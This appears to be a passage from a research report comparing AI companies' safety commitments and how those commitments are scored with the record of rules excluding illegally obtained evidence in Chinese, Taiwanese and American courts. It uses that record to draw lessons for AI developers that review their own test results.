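Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attributed to market forces, since doing so also advertises the product. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking and similar methods of identifying AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Without the four indicators on this subject, the mean would drop to about 47%. The companies did worse on the indicators closest to a release decision. The team found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies and external red-teaming at eight, and only five had reported their safety evaluations.

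The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the earlier start may not explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the companies with the highest scores may have changed the least. The researchers recommend that companies publish what they did to fulfil each commitment, and especially whether the commitment changed what they did.

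Stelling and colleagues, working for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored only the text of the frameworks and gave firm promises more credit than vague ones. They describe their standard as aspirational, so the median score of 18% is not a compliance rate. A better yardstick is the 51% a company would score by copying the best existing clause on every criterion. By that measure, the typical framework contains about a third of what AI developers have already shown they are willing to promise.

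On such a test, a careful company with a vague document will score lower than a company that ignores a well-written one. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could come about. AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, because it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

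The Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring conduct. For its summer 2026 index, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. For risk assessment, they graded the tests that companies had carried out rather than the ones they had promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in this area. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that developers sometimes paid the external testers.

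Even here, most of the evidence comes from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Its own reviewers graded the area on safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Because the two rankings share some evidence, Anthropic's first place in both is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

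Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below a C+. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition where it stopped answering the survey, so its lower rank may partly reflect missing information. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. This finding is more informative because anyone can compare the old texts with the new ones.

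### The companies' objections

Some companies think they deserved higher scores. Meta claimed to have met the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting, but counted information as shared with other companies only if it wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. The researchers withheld the point because Salesforce had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems. Both disputes arose partly because the commitments never defined what would count as fulfilling them. Some commitments also made little sense for particular signatories. For example, companies that largely don't develop models promised to protect model weights.

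The French developer Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, rejected the index's approach. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can modify the models and run them on their own computers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that the index penalises open models, which users can equip with the safety controls they need and outsiders can examine. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his organisation had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

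Mistral is right about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once customers have the weights. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all release open models, and they took four of the last five places. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral was one of the six companies that had promised one in Seoul and not delivered it.

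Axios cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. This could make the grades harsher, though it wouldn't explain the differences between companies. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he did not name a release that had changed as a result. He took the growing number of replies as a sign that companies care.

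## China's ban on illegally obtained confessions in everyday court practice

Researchers can more easily find out whether a rule of evidence changes decisions in courts than in AI companies, because courts keep records of individual cases. They can count how often defendants ask a judge to exclude evidence, how often the judge looks into the request and excludes something, and whether the verdict changes. Chinese authorities have issued four versions of the exclusionary rule since 1998, most more detailed than the last, and several teams have studied what trial courts did with them.

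China's first Criminal Procedure Law (1979) prohibited torture in interrogations but did not bar courts from using the resulting confessions. Police continued to torture suspects. *Torture and Exclusion of Evidence in China* (Guo 2019) cites official statistics showing more than 400 cases of confession under torture in most years of the 1990s. In 1993 and 1994 alone, 241 people died.

### Four versions of the rule

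In 1998 the Supreme People's Court issued a judicial interpretation (instructions to lower courts on how to apply a law) that prohibited courts from basing a conviction on statements investigators had obtained by torture, threats, false promises or fraud. But there was no workable procedure for challenging a confession, and Chen Ruihua (2011) concludes in *China's New Exclusionary Rule* that courts failed to apply the ban for more than a decade.

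A scandal led to the next version. In 1999 a court gave Zhao Zuohai, a villager from Henan province, a suspended death sentence for murdering another villager, after police abused him for weeks until he confessed. In 2010, after Zhao had spent 11 years in prison, the supposed victim came home to claim welfare benefits. The Supreme People's Court, the national prosecutors' office and three ministries, including the one that runs the police, then quickly issued joint rules on excluding evidence. Lewis (2011) argues in *Controlling Abuse to Maintain Control* that the government mainly wanted to contain public anger, a motive that fits the theory of decoupling.

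In March 2012 the legislature incorporated the rules into a revised Criminal Procedure Law, which took effect in January 2013, according to China Law & Policy's *Margaret K. Lewis* (2012). The revised law also required interrogations in major cases to be recorded. In June 2017 the same five bodies issued more detailed rules.

| | What courts must exclude | Who has to prove what | How a hearing starts |
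|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of 1998 | Statements obtained by torture, threats, false promises, fraud or other illegal means | Not specified | Not specified |
| Rules of 2010 | Confessions obtained by torture or other illegal means, and witness statements obtained by violence or threats | The defendant provides leads, then the prosecution proves that the confession was lawful | The defence makes a request and provides leads |
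| Law of 2012 | The same, and the court must also exclude a confession if it cannot rule out illegal means | The prosecution proves that it was lawful | A judge suspects illegality, or the defence makes a request with supporting information |
| Rules of 2017 | Also confessions obtained by specified threats or unlawful confinement, and many repetitions of a tortured confession | The prosecution, which can also use custody and medical records | A request with leads before trial requires a pretrial conference, and the court investigates at trial if it still has doubts |

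Courts treat physical evidence more leniently. Since 2010, they have had to exclude it only if the illegality could seriously affect the fairness of the trial and the authorities have neither corrected nor explained it. Guo takes this as a sign that the system puts preventing false evidence ahead of preventing illegal police work. Torture can make a suspect confess to something he didn't do, but an illegal search doesn't change a knife that the police find.

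### Requests, hearings and exclusions

Six months after the 2010 rules took effect, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court admitted that courts had not strictly implemented them. *Tortuous Progress* (Daum, 2011) reviews press reports on the first cases. Only about 20% of fifty defence lawyers surveyed had tried to use the rules. All who tried reported little effect, and in one case the judges ignored the lawyer's request.

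Some judges misunderstood the burden of proof. Song Liguang, an official accused of taking bribes, testified that investigators had suspended him by his arms, shocked him with an electric prod and once questioned him for five days without a break. He identified the detention centre and named nine offenders. The court ruled that he had not provided "concrete leads" and refused to help his lawyer gather more evidence.

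Judges could also be too easily satisfied by the prosecution's proof that a confession was obtained legally. The 2010 rules listed acceptable kinds of proof, including written explanations signed or sealed by the investigators. A law professor described a case from before the rules in which a judge acquitted a defendant because the key confession was forced. Once the rules were in force, prosecutors appealed with a signed statement that there had been no torture, and the court immediately admitted the confession. Daum feared that a list meant to make prosecutors prove confessions were legal could make them harder to exclude.

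*Statistics on the Implementation of Exclusionary Rules in China* (Jiang and Han, 2018) summarises a survey of judges at a court in Guangzhou, which suggests that such documents remained the usual proof. When the defence demanded proof that the police had acted lawfully, prosecutors relied on stamped explanations in about 85% of cases before the 2010 rules and about 80% afterwards. The judges estimated that defendants challenged confessions in about 30% of cases under the new rules and gave some lead in 55% of those. The courts found illegal evidence in 5% of the cases with a lead, or less than 1% of all cases. These figures are estimates from a single court.

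Jiang and Han report case counts for four courts in one province, from the higher court down to two local ones, for the year to December 2013. Defendants requested exclusion in 104 of 3,832 cases (2.7%), and the courts investigated 50 of those requests (48.1%). Figures for four courts in Chengdu in 2013, apparently from the same survey, show that judges excluded evidence in only ten cases and convicted the defendant in all ten.

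In eight of the ten cases, the judges excluded a confession but still had other evidence, including further confessions by the same defendant. Police in China usually question a suspect several times, and neither the 2010 rules nor the 2012 law addressed repeated confessions. If officers tortured a man into confessing on Monday and he repeated the confession on Thursday, a judge could exclude the first and convict him on the second. In the other two cases, the judges excluded an expert opinion, and the prosecutors obtained a new one with the same conclusion.

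Some judges in Chengdu admitted in interviews that they considered the verdict before deciding whether to exclude a confession. One said they excluded illegal evidence only if enough other evidence remained to convict. A judge who does this consistently can exclude many confessions without changing any verdicts.

In her own survey, Guo found that excluding confessions had no effect on conviction rates, but that interrogators had begun to pay attention to whether their methods were legal. Between October 2012 and December 2013, her research centre held 17 workshops in ten cities with more than 500 judges, prosecutors, police officers, defence lawyers and officials. It also sent questionnaires to prosecutors and collected about 50 cases. Guo inferred the change among interrogators from their questions and behaviour at the workshops. This is weak evidence of what they did in interrogation rooms,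 and few police officers attended.

Participants also told her that beatings had become rare since 2010. Interrogators had instead turned to what Chinese law calls disguised corporal punishment, such as keeping suspects awake, hungry or cold, or making them hold painful positions. Even if the rule caused this change, it may have replaced one form of coercion with another that was harder to prove.

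Lin, Chen and Wang (2019), in *Regulating the power of Chinese police through the exclusionary rule*, reached a harsher conclusion. They examined 90 wrongful convictions, survey answers from 557 lawyers and 125 court documents on the exclusion of illegal confessions. In their view, the written rule was great progress, but police interrogations remained "largely unrestrained in practice". None of the three sources is a representative sample of interrogations. Wrongful convictions are by definition cases in which the system failed, and they can take a decade to come to light, as Zhao's did, so some may be poor evidence of how the new rule works. Defence lawyers see the police as opponents, which may bias their answers. Still, it is significant that all three sources supported the same conclusion.

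The low number of exclusions does not prove that the rule failed. Courts in the United States also exclude evidence in only a small share of cases, and if every officer obeyed the rule, there would be nothing to exclude. Some exclusions also happen before trial. According to official figures cited by Jiang and Han, Chinese prosecutors excluded illegal evidence in 1,285 cases in 2013 and 2014 before deciding on an arrest or a charge. The stronger evidence of failure is that courts dismissed detailed allegations like Song's without making the prosecution disprove them.

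### Four causes of the gap

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between law and practice to vague rules, dependence on confessions, a commitment to fighting crime and weak checks between the agencies.

The rules were vague enough for police to interpret them narrowly. The 2012 law excluded confessions obtained by torture "or other illegal means" but did not define them. An interpretation by the Supreme People's Court added methods that cause severe pain or suffering, but did not specify how many hours of questioning or lost sleep would qualify. In 2013 the court listed cold, hunger, heat and sleep deprivation in an opinion on wrongful convictions. The 2017 rules left out that list and did not mention inducement or deception.

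Participants in Guo's workshops complained most about vague legislation. But judges and prosecutors have a reason to blame the legislature, since otherwise they would have to blame themselves or each other. Vague legislation also cannot explain why a court ignored a request or placed the burden of proof on a defendant when the rules placed it on the prosecution.

Police also needed strong proof to secure a conviction but had poor tools for collecting evidence other than confessions, so, according to Lin and colleagues, they often needed a confession, even an illegal one. The 2012 law barred police from forcing suspects to incriminate themselves but still required suspects to answer questions truthfully. The police had opposed a right to silence because they expected it to lead to fewer confessions.

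Officials in all the agencies also cared more about fighting crime than about fair procedure. Daum quotes a scholar who thought that many judges still regarded police and prosecutors as allies and defendants as the enemy. A judge with this attitude sees excluding a confession he believes as helping a criminal escape.

Finally, the agencies had little power or incentive to check each other. Prosecutors supervise investigations, but they also need the confessions to win their cases. In a survey of 642 lawyers, judges, prosecutors and police officers that Jiang and Han cite, 79.7% of the lawyers said that prosecutors did not respond to allegations of torture, and 45.7% of the prosecutors said they would not address them. Judges had reason to be careful because police chiefs often held senior positions on the local Party committees that controlled the courts' funding and appointments. According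 to Guo, police and prosecutors also received a negative evaluation if an exclusion led to an acquittal, and they blamed the court.

The rules even required the police to exclude evidence they had obtained illegally. People involved in the drafting told Guo that the police representative had asked for the power to exclude evidence because the courts and prosecutors were getting it and the police did not want to lose face. Recording could have provided an independent check on interrogations, including those conducted by prosecutors. But in 2013, two-thirds of the 96 prosecutors' offices in Fujian province had only one employee to make recordings, so interrogators sometimes recorded their own interrogations.

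A judge may admit a doubtful confession because the rule is unclear, he has no other evidence, he wants to convict, or he fears the police chief. The study by Lin and colleagues cannot show how much each cause contributed, since all four were present at once.

### Did the rule need more time?

Supporters of the reform objected that early sceptics, including Lewis and Rho (2011), had judged it too soon. Victoria Time argued in *Evidence Gathering* that a rule transplanted from another legal system takes considerable time to evaluate, and that scholars should wait for enough cases. The head of a Beijing lawyers' committee made a similar point about judges, comparing them to people who had always used chopsticks and now had to learn to use a knife and fork.

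Later data from Chengdu partly support this. Between February 2015 and December 2016, the city's courts tried 454 contested or serious cases under a new procedure. Every defendant had a lawyer, and judges heard requests to exclude evidence at the start of the trial. Prosecutors often had to play recordings of the interrogations, and the court could summon the police officers. Defendants requested exclusion in 97 cases, and judges granted the request at least in part in 30 of them (31%). In 336 cases under the ordinary procedure, defendants made only 15 requests, of which 7 partly succeeded. In 2013, fewer than one request in ten had succeeded.

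The courts chose which cases to try under the new procedure, so its effect could be smaller than these figures suggest. The number of exclusions per trial also cannot be compared with 2013, because the later samples left out the simple, uncontested cases. None of the 30 exclusions under the new procedure led to an acquittal, although prosecutors withdrew some charges and the courts reported a major effect on the conviction or sentence in four cases.

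An earlier pilot in the city of Yancheng had also produced more requests. In the six months from May 2010, defendants requested exclusion in 5.2% of cases at the three participating courts, compared with 0.6% at the city's other six. More defendants at the three courts also had lawyers. But Rho points out that the organisers had approached the local police and had the active support of the Party committee responsible for legal affairs, conditions that were not typical of China. According to Guo, lawyers represented defendants in 20.2% of criminal cases nationally in 2015.

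National figures were much less encouraging. According to a senior judge of the Supreme People's Court, Chinese courts excluded illegal evidence in 2,765 of more than 3.2 million criminal cases from 2014 to 2016, or fewer than one in a thousand. In January 2015, Caixin's *Courts Slow to Throw Illegally Collected Evidence Out of Trials* reported that a court had refused a request from Tian Wenchang, a prominent defence lawyer, to exclude evidence. Four years earlier, Tian had publicly urged his colleagues to make more use of the new rules.

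The 2017 rules were supposed to solve the problem of repeated confessions. Under Article 5, courts must exclude a later confession that resembles one obtained by torture if the suspect made it under the influence of that torture. Courts can still admit the later confession if the police replace the interrogators after confirming, or failing to rule out, that illegal methods were used. The new interrogators must tell the suspect his rights and the consequences of confessing, and he must then confess voluntarily. Courts can also admit a later confession that a prosecutor or judge obtains after giving the suspect the same information. Guo reports concern that a suspect may still be afraid after the interrogators change. Mou and Chen (2024), in *Unpacking the exclusionary rule of repeated confessions in China*, examined 113 cases and found that courts applied the article inconsistently.

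The first six months were too short a test of the rules. Judges in Chengdu later became more willing to exclude evidence, at least in contested cases. However, more than a decade after the first detailed rules, courts still disagreed about the exception that can make an exclusion pointless. More time is unlikely to help much unless the conditions that made the Chengdu trials different, above all access to a lawyer and to interrogation recordings, become common. The 2017 rules let the authorities decide whether the defence may obtain recordings that the prosecution has not handed over.

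### What changed practice in Taiwan

Taiwan is a useful comparison because it has much in common with China, including a traditional reliance on confessions and an expectation that judges find the truth. The code that took effect there in 1945 prohibited coerced confessions. Yu-Jie Chen writes in *One Problem, Two Paths* (2011) that courts rarely excluded such confessions under martial law, which lasted until 1987, because defendants could hardly ever prove coercion.

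Taiwan had a scandal like Zhao's in 1982, when Wang Ying-Xian killed himself after police tortured him into confessing to a bank robbery. Soon afterwards they caught the real robber. The legislature responded by allowing suspects to have a lawyer during interrogation. Police got around this by writing in the record that the suspect did not want one, and prosecutors sometimes summoned suspects as witnesses, who had no right to a lawyer. Lawyers were also scarce. Only 782 people passed the bar examination between 1950 and 1988, in a population that reached about 20 million. According to *The Evolution and Revolution of Taiwan's Criminal Justice* (Wang, 2020), it was not unusual for a defence lawyer to say nothing even at trial. In a small survey in 1995, 35 of 46 legal professionals and police officers thought that police still used torture.

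Practice changed after Taiwan became a democracy and its courts gained independence. In 1997 and 1998 the legislature introduced a right to silence and required police and prosecutors to record every interrogation in full. By 2003 it had made prosecutors responsible for proving that a confession was voluntary and provided lawyers for poor defendants at trial. Courts also could not convict anyone on a confession alone. By 2011, Chen writes, defendants seldom claimed that police had beaten them, though they still complained of other illegal tactics. Courts remained reluctant to exclude physical evidence, especially in serious cases.

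Chen says the exclusionary rule contributed a lot, but only in combination with independent courts, stronger lawyers, a free press and the other reforms. There are no figures on how often Taiwanese courts excluded confessions, and she calls for research on whether the rule deterred police. Since so much changed at once, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one reform. It does suggest that a preference for truth over procedure need not prevent progress on coerced confessions. Of the four causes Lin and colleagues identify in China, weak checks changed most clearly in Taiwan.

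### Lessons for organisations that review their own evidence

Some of the ways Chinese courts and police got around the rule would also work in an AI company, although a company that relies on its own unchecked test results, unlike an officer who tortures a suspect, is not committing a crime. Executives who may not count an unverified test result could instead count an expert's opinion based on it, much as judges relied on a second confession. They might also accept a signed assurance from the team that ran the test, as some Chinese courts accepted signed denials of torture.

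A company could also act like the judges who excluded confessions only when they could convict anyway. Its executives could set aside unverified results when the remaining evidence supported release, and find a reason to count them when it did not. Detecting this would require records of many decisions. A company's internal reviewers also lack the separation that Chinese judges had, since the judges belonged to a different institution from the police.

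However, excluding a confession has different consequences from excluding a test result. A judge who excludes a true confession may free a murderer, and public pressure to punish criminals discourages judges from doing so. Excluding a favourable test result usually just delays a product, so public pressure might well favour exclusion after a serious accident.

A defendant knows how the police treated him and has a strong reason to challenge his confession. In Chengdu, requests to exclude evidence were far more common in trials where every defendant had a lawyer. When a company decides whether to release an AI model, the people the model might harm usually have nobody to challenge the company's tests on their behalf.

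## How American courts and police apply rules that exclude evidence

American courts exclude evidence under two rules that researchers have studied for decades. The exclusionary rule applies to evidence from illegal searches, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies to unreliable expert testimony. A judge decides what to exclude under both rules. *Exclusionary Rules in China* (Yi, 2015) calls the American exclusionary rule "judge-controlled" and the Chinese one "judge-shared" because police and prosecutors in China share the duty to exclude evidence with the courts.

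In 1957 police in Cleveland forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house while looking for a man they wanted to question about a bombing. They found obscene books, and an Ohio court convicted her of possessing them. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and ruled that state courts must exclude evidence from searches that violate the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Federal courts had excluded such evidence since 1914.

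An illegal search does not make a gun less reliable as evidence, so the Supreme Court justified the exclusionary rule mainly as a deterrent to the police. In *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (1970), Oaks pointed out that none of the judges and prominent scholars who praised this deterrent effect had offered substantial evidence for it, and he set out to find some.

### How often judges suppress evidence

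A defendant who wants a judge to exclude evidence files a motion to suppress it. Oaks examined such motions in the cases of 957 defendants charged with gambling, narcotics or weapons offences in Chicago on 12 sample days in 1969. Judges granted the motions of 45% of the gambling defendants, 33% of the narcotics defendants and 24% of those accused of carrying a concealed weapon, and all the defendants whose motions were granted went free.

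Illinois had adopted an exclusionary rule long before 1950, so Chicago's police had decades to get used to it. Oaks thought that if they had been serious about following the law on searches, they would have lost far fewer cases. In gambling cases they may not have minded losing, and excluding evidence doesn't deter an officer who has no interest in a conviction. Students who studied the same court in 1950, when 76% of gambling defendants had the evidence against them suppressed, suggested that the police were using raids to harass gamblers.

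Judges in Washington, D.C., suppressed evidence for only 4% of felony narcotics charges and 1% of felony weapons charges. Prosecutors there reviewed every case before it reached a court and dropped roughly a tenth of the charges, some because they expected a judge to suppress the evidence. Chicago's prosecutors did almost no such screening. The same illegal search could therefore lead to suppression in Chicago but never come before a judge in Washington, so the low rates don't show that Washington's police were more law-abiding.

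Later researchers disagreed about what to count. The National Institute of Justice, the research branch of the Department of Justice, studied California from 1976 to 1979 in *The Effects of the Exclusionary Rule* (1982). Prosecutors rejected 4,130 felony arrests mainly because of problems with a search, which was 4.8% of all the felony arrests they rejected. Nearly three-quarters of the 4,130 were drug cases. In one Los Angeles County office, prosecutors rejected 32.5% of felony drug arrests because of search problems. The institute concluded that the rule had a "major impact".

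Davies (1983), in *Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)*, called this conclusion misleading and exaggerated. The 4.8% is a share of rejected arrests, and prosecutors accept most arrests. They rejected only 0.8% of all felony arrests in California because of illegal searches. The two percentages imply that they rejected about 86,000 of some 516,000 arrests for any reason. The rate of rejection for illegal searches was 2.4% for drug arrests and below 0.3% for all others. Davies estimated that illegal searches caused the loss of at most about 2.35% of felony arrests across all stages, including court.

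Studies of court cases produced similarly low figures. Nardulli's *Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule* (1983) covers 7,500 cases in nine medium-sized counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants tried to suppress physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. Prosecutors lost 46 cases in total because of the rules on searches, confessions and identifications, and most of these involved first offenders or crimes that would have brought less than six months in prison. *Societal Costs of the Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (Nardulli, 1987) reports a higher rate of successful motions, 1.77%, in 2,759 Chicago cases. That rate is still far below what Oaks found, but Oaks looked only at the offences in which suppression was most common.

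The federal figures were lower still. *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), a study by Congress's General Accounting Office, covers 2,804 cases from the summer of 1978. Of the defendants whom federal prosecutors declined to prosecute, only 0.4% were declined because of a problem with a search. Of those they did prosecute, 11% filed a motion to suppress evidence from a search.

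### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

These figures measure how many prosecutions are lost because of the rule, not how many illegal searches it prevents. Suppose two police departments each make 1,000 drug arrests, and judges suppress the evidence in ten cases from each, a rate of 1%. Officers in the first department made ten honest mistakes and otherwise searched legally. Officers in the second searched illegally 200 times and lied convincingly about 190 of those searches.

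A high rate is easier to interpret, since it means that many officers broke the rule and judges enforced it, but it can't show what the officers would have done without the rule. Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, concluded from motions in Chicago that the rule had little effect on how the police collected evidence. But motions can only reveal illegal searches that happened despite the rule. Police may also have illegally searched many people and found nothing, and those people never had a criminal trial at which to object.

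Even if police always tried to follow the rules, their honest mistakes should lead courts to suppress evidence fairly often. *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule* (Heffernan and Lovely, 1991) studied four police departments and found that even extensively trained officers misjudged the legality of searches about a quarter of the time. Everyday searches may be easier to judge than the ones in the study, but a suppression rate below 1% is probably too low to be explained only by officers following the rules.

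Oaks tried to get around the problem by comparing police records from before and after *Mapp*. In Cincinnati he found no change in narcotics or weapons arrests that he could connect with the decision. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year to 308, but the police had started cutting back on gambling raids in 1959, two years before the ruling. Some officers also told him they had to break the rules to recover stolen property. If so, he reasoned, obeying the rules would make them recover less. From 1962 to 1967 Cincinnati's police recovered about the same share of stolen property as police in Toronto, where courts had no exclusionary rule, but Cincinnati's share fell gradually from 1963 while Toronto's rose.

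Oaks concluded that the data gave little support to the theory that excluding evidence deters illegal searches, but did not disprove it. He still wanted to abolish the exclusionary rule for searches and let victims sue the officers or their employers instead.

### Warrants and training after *Mapp*

Other evidence suggests that *Mapp* did change how police departments worked, at least in states that had previously admitted illegally obtained evidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Exclusionary Rule*, police in major cities went from obtaining a handful of search warrants a year to hundreds, and departments began to teach the law on searches. Bandes (2018) writes that there may have been no such training before officers faced the threat of exclusion. People could already sue the police for an illegal search, but that had evidently not been enough to bring about these changes.

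For *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence* (1987), Myron Orfield interviewed 22 Chicago narcotics officers and traced what happened after nine suppressions of evidence. He reported better training and more use of warrants, and found that both police and prosecutors had set up procedures to keep searches legal. Officers learned from the narcotics courts what the Fourth Amendment required. They also felt punished when they lost a conviction or had to sit through an embarrassing hearing.

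Orfield claimed to have documented a significant deterrent effect. A student reviewer on a Wake Forest University website objects that the study is anecdotal, has no controls and probably could not be repeated. The officers also had a reason to describe themselves as law-abiding. But their accounts showed how the rule could work, which Oaks's statistics could not show. Narcotics officers wanted convictions, so losing evidence hurt them in a way it did not hurt officers who raided gambling dens to harass the owners.

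### "Dropped" drugs and police perjury

An officer who wants a conviction can also get evidence admitted by lying about the search. If he reaches into a man's pocket without legal grounds and finds heroin, a judge should suppress it. But if the man drops the heroin as the officer approaches, the officer can legally pick it up and arrest him. After *Mapp*, New York officers testified much more often that suspects had dropped their drugs.

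New York had refused to adopt an exclusionary rule before the Supreme Court imposed one, so *Mapp* was a real change there. Law students at Columbia University compared officers' accounts of misdemeanour narcotics arrests over six months before the decision and the same six months a year later. Oaks reprints their figures:

| | Narcotics Bureau before *Mapp* | Narcotics Bureau after *Mapp* | Uniformed officers before *Mapp* | Uniformed officers after *Mapp* |
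|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 1,468 | 726 | 316 | 330 |
| Drugs hidden on the suspect | 35% | 3% | 31% | 9% |
| Drugs dropped or thrown to the ground | 17% | 43% | 14% | 21% |

The Narcotics Bureau's specialists made half as many arrests as before. The students took this as a sign that the Bureau had relied heavily on illegal searches and then stopped. They thought the Bureau could change quickly because it was small and its commanders controlled it closely. The share of arrests involving "dropped" drugs rose mainly because other arrests fell sharply. Based on the percentages, the number of "dropped" drug arrests rose from about 250 to about 310.

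The uniformed officers made about as many arrests as before but described them differently, and the students interpreted this as fabrication. Two judges and two prosecutors whom the students interviewed also believed that officers were inventing evidence. Police and prosecutors gave Oaks an innocent explanation: an officer without a warrant might rush at a suspect, hoping that he would panic and throw his drugs away. Oaks also objected that the figures did not show that the Narcotics Bureau's remaining arrests were legal. Without independent records of what happened in the street, neither he nor the students could settle the question.

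Later evidence makes the innocent explanation less convincing, at least as a full account. In the early 1990s, a commission under Judge Milton Mollen investigated corruption in the New York police. Officers told it about standard stories for covering up illegal searches. After searching a car without grounds, for instance, they would claim that it had run a red light and that they had then seen drugs in plain view. The practice was so common in some precincts that officers had a word for it, "testilying". *Testilying* (Slobogin, 1996) adds that supervisors sometimes taught officers how to lie.

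In a second Chicago study, published in 1992, Orfield asked judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers about perjury. Respondents estimated that officers lied between 20% and 50% of the time when testifying about searches. Slightly more than half believed that prosecutors knew, or had reason to know, of fabrication at suppression hearings at least half the time. Of the prosecutors, 89% said this happened at least some of the time. Slobogin calls the results stunning because they did not come only from defence lawyers.

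One former prosecutor described a common way of steering an officer's testimony by telling the officer which version of events would win the case and which would lose it. Eleven respondents, including two judges, did not consider lying at a suppression hearing to be perjury. Seventy percent of all respondents said judges sometimes admitted evidence they should have suppressed, because suppressing it seemed unjust. Judges in Chengdu, China, described similar reasoning about confessions.

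Only 27 to 41 people answered each question, and they were estimating how often others lied. Defence lawyers gave much higher estimates than the group as a whole. The prosecutors' answers are stronger evidence because they reflect badly on their own profession. Narcotics officers largely agreed with the prosecutors. In Orfield's earlier study, 76% said police shaded the facts about their grounds for a search, though 56% thought outright perjury was infrequent.

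Slobogin offers several reasons why prosecutors and judges tolerate police perjury. Prosecutors need the police to make their cases. Many prosecutors and judges share the officer's aim of convicting a guilty person, and judges do not like to call officers liars when they see them regularly in court. They are also often unsure whether an officer is lying, because the dispute is between an officer trained in the law and a defendant whom few people trust.

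The problem has continued since these studies. *Fear and Silence* (2023), a report on Cook County, the court system Orfield studied, describes how prosecutors and judges allow or encourage false police reports. The Cato Institute (2024) also concludes that police commonly lie in testimony and are rarely punished for it.

Slobogin, like Oaks, wanted to replace exclusion with payments to victims of illegal searches. An officer who knows that an illegal search will free a criminal has a strong motive to lie, and the judge has a motive to believe him. Both motives would be weaker if the conviction stood and the victim of the search were paid. But an officer facing a damages claim would still have a reason to lie, and the possibility of lawsuits had done little to change police practice before *Mapp*. Kamisar (2003), a leading defender of the exclusionary rule, devotes part of his argument to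 police perjury and what he calls judicial "winking".

Slobogin also considered ways to check an officer's story. India and France require members of the public to be present when police search a house, and he suggested video recordings as a substitute. Either would give a judge evidence beyond the accounts of the officer and the defendant, though police could still choose the witnesses or decide when to turn on the camera.

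### The good-faith exception

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court narrowed the exclusionary rule. California police had searched several homes under a warrant that a judge should not have issued, because the police had too little evidence of a crime. The Court still admitted the evidence from the searches. It reasoned that the rule exists to deter police misconduct, and that excluding the evidence would not deter officers who had reasonably relied on a judge's approval. Police Magazine describes this as an exception for good-faith mistakes. The exception does not cover officers who knowingly or recklessly mislead the judge, or a warrant so weak that no reasonable officer would trust it.

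The Court cited Davies's low estimates of lost arrests, but said that even small percentages could mean a large number of criminals were released. Davies had argued a year earlier that an exception for faulty warrants would save very few cases. Bandes reports that judges suppressed evidence in under 5% of cases with warrants, and that the rule prevented at most 1.4% of convictions in those cases.

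The exception gives officers a reason to ask a judge before they search. But it makes the honesty of their warrant applications more important, and judges can't easily check whether the applications are honest. In one Massachusetts case described by Slobogin, the court concluded that an informant called "John" had probably never existed. Police had named him as the source for 31 warrants in ten months.

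In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Court went further and admitted evidence from an arrest that police made because of an error in another department's records. It generally reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent violations, and for some repeated carelessness. A similar exception for AI companies would let executives rely on a test report that turned out to be unverified, as long as they had reasonably believed it had been verified. They would have little reason to ask how the report was checked.

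### Unreliable expert evidence

The rule on expert testimony is closer to a ban on unverified safety evidence, because one of its main concerns is whether anyone has tested the expert's methods. Its modern form comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning sickness drug for their children's birth defects. Lower courts had rejected the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the sole test in federal courts and set out a broader inquiry under Rule 702. Judges now consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field accept it.

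In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A strict reading would have threatened many methods that prosecutors had used for decades, such as comparing bite marks, bullets and fingerprints. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed these methods in *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It found that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or source consistently and with high certainty. The council also concluded that courts had failed to deal with the problem.

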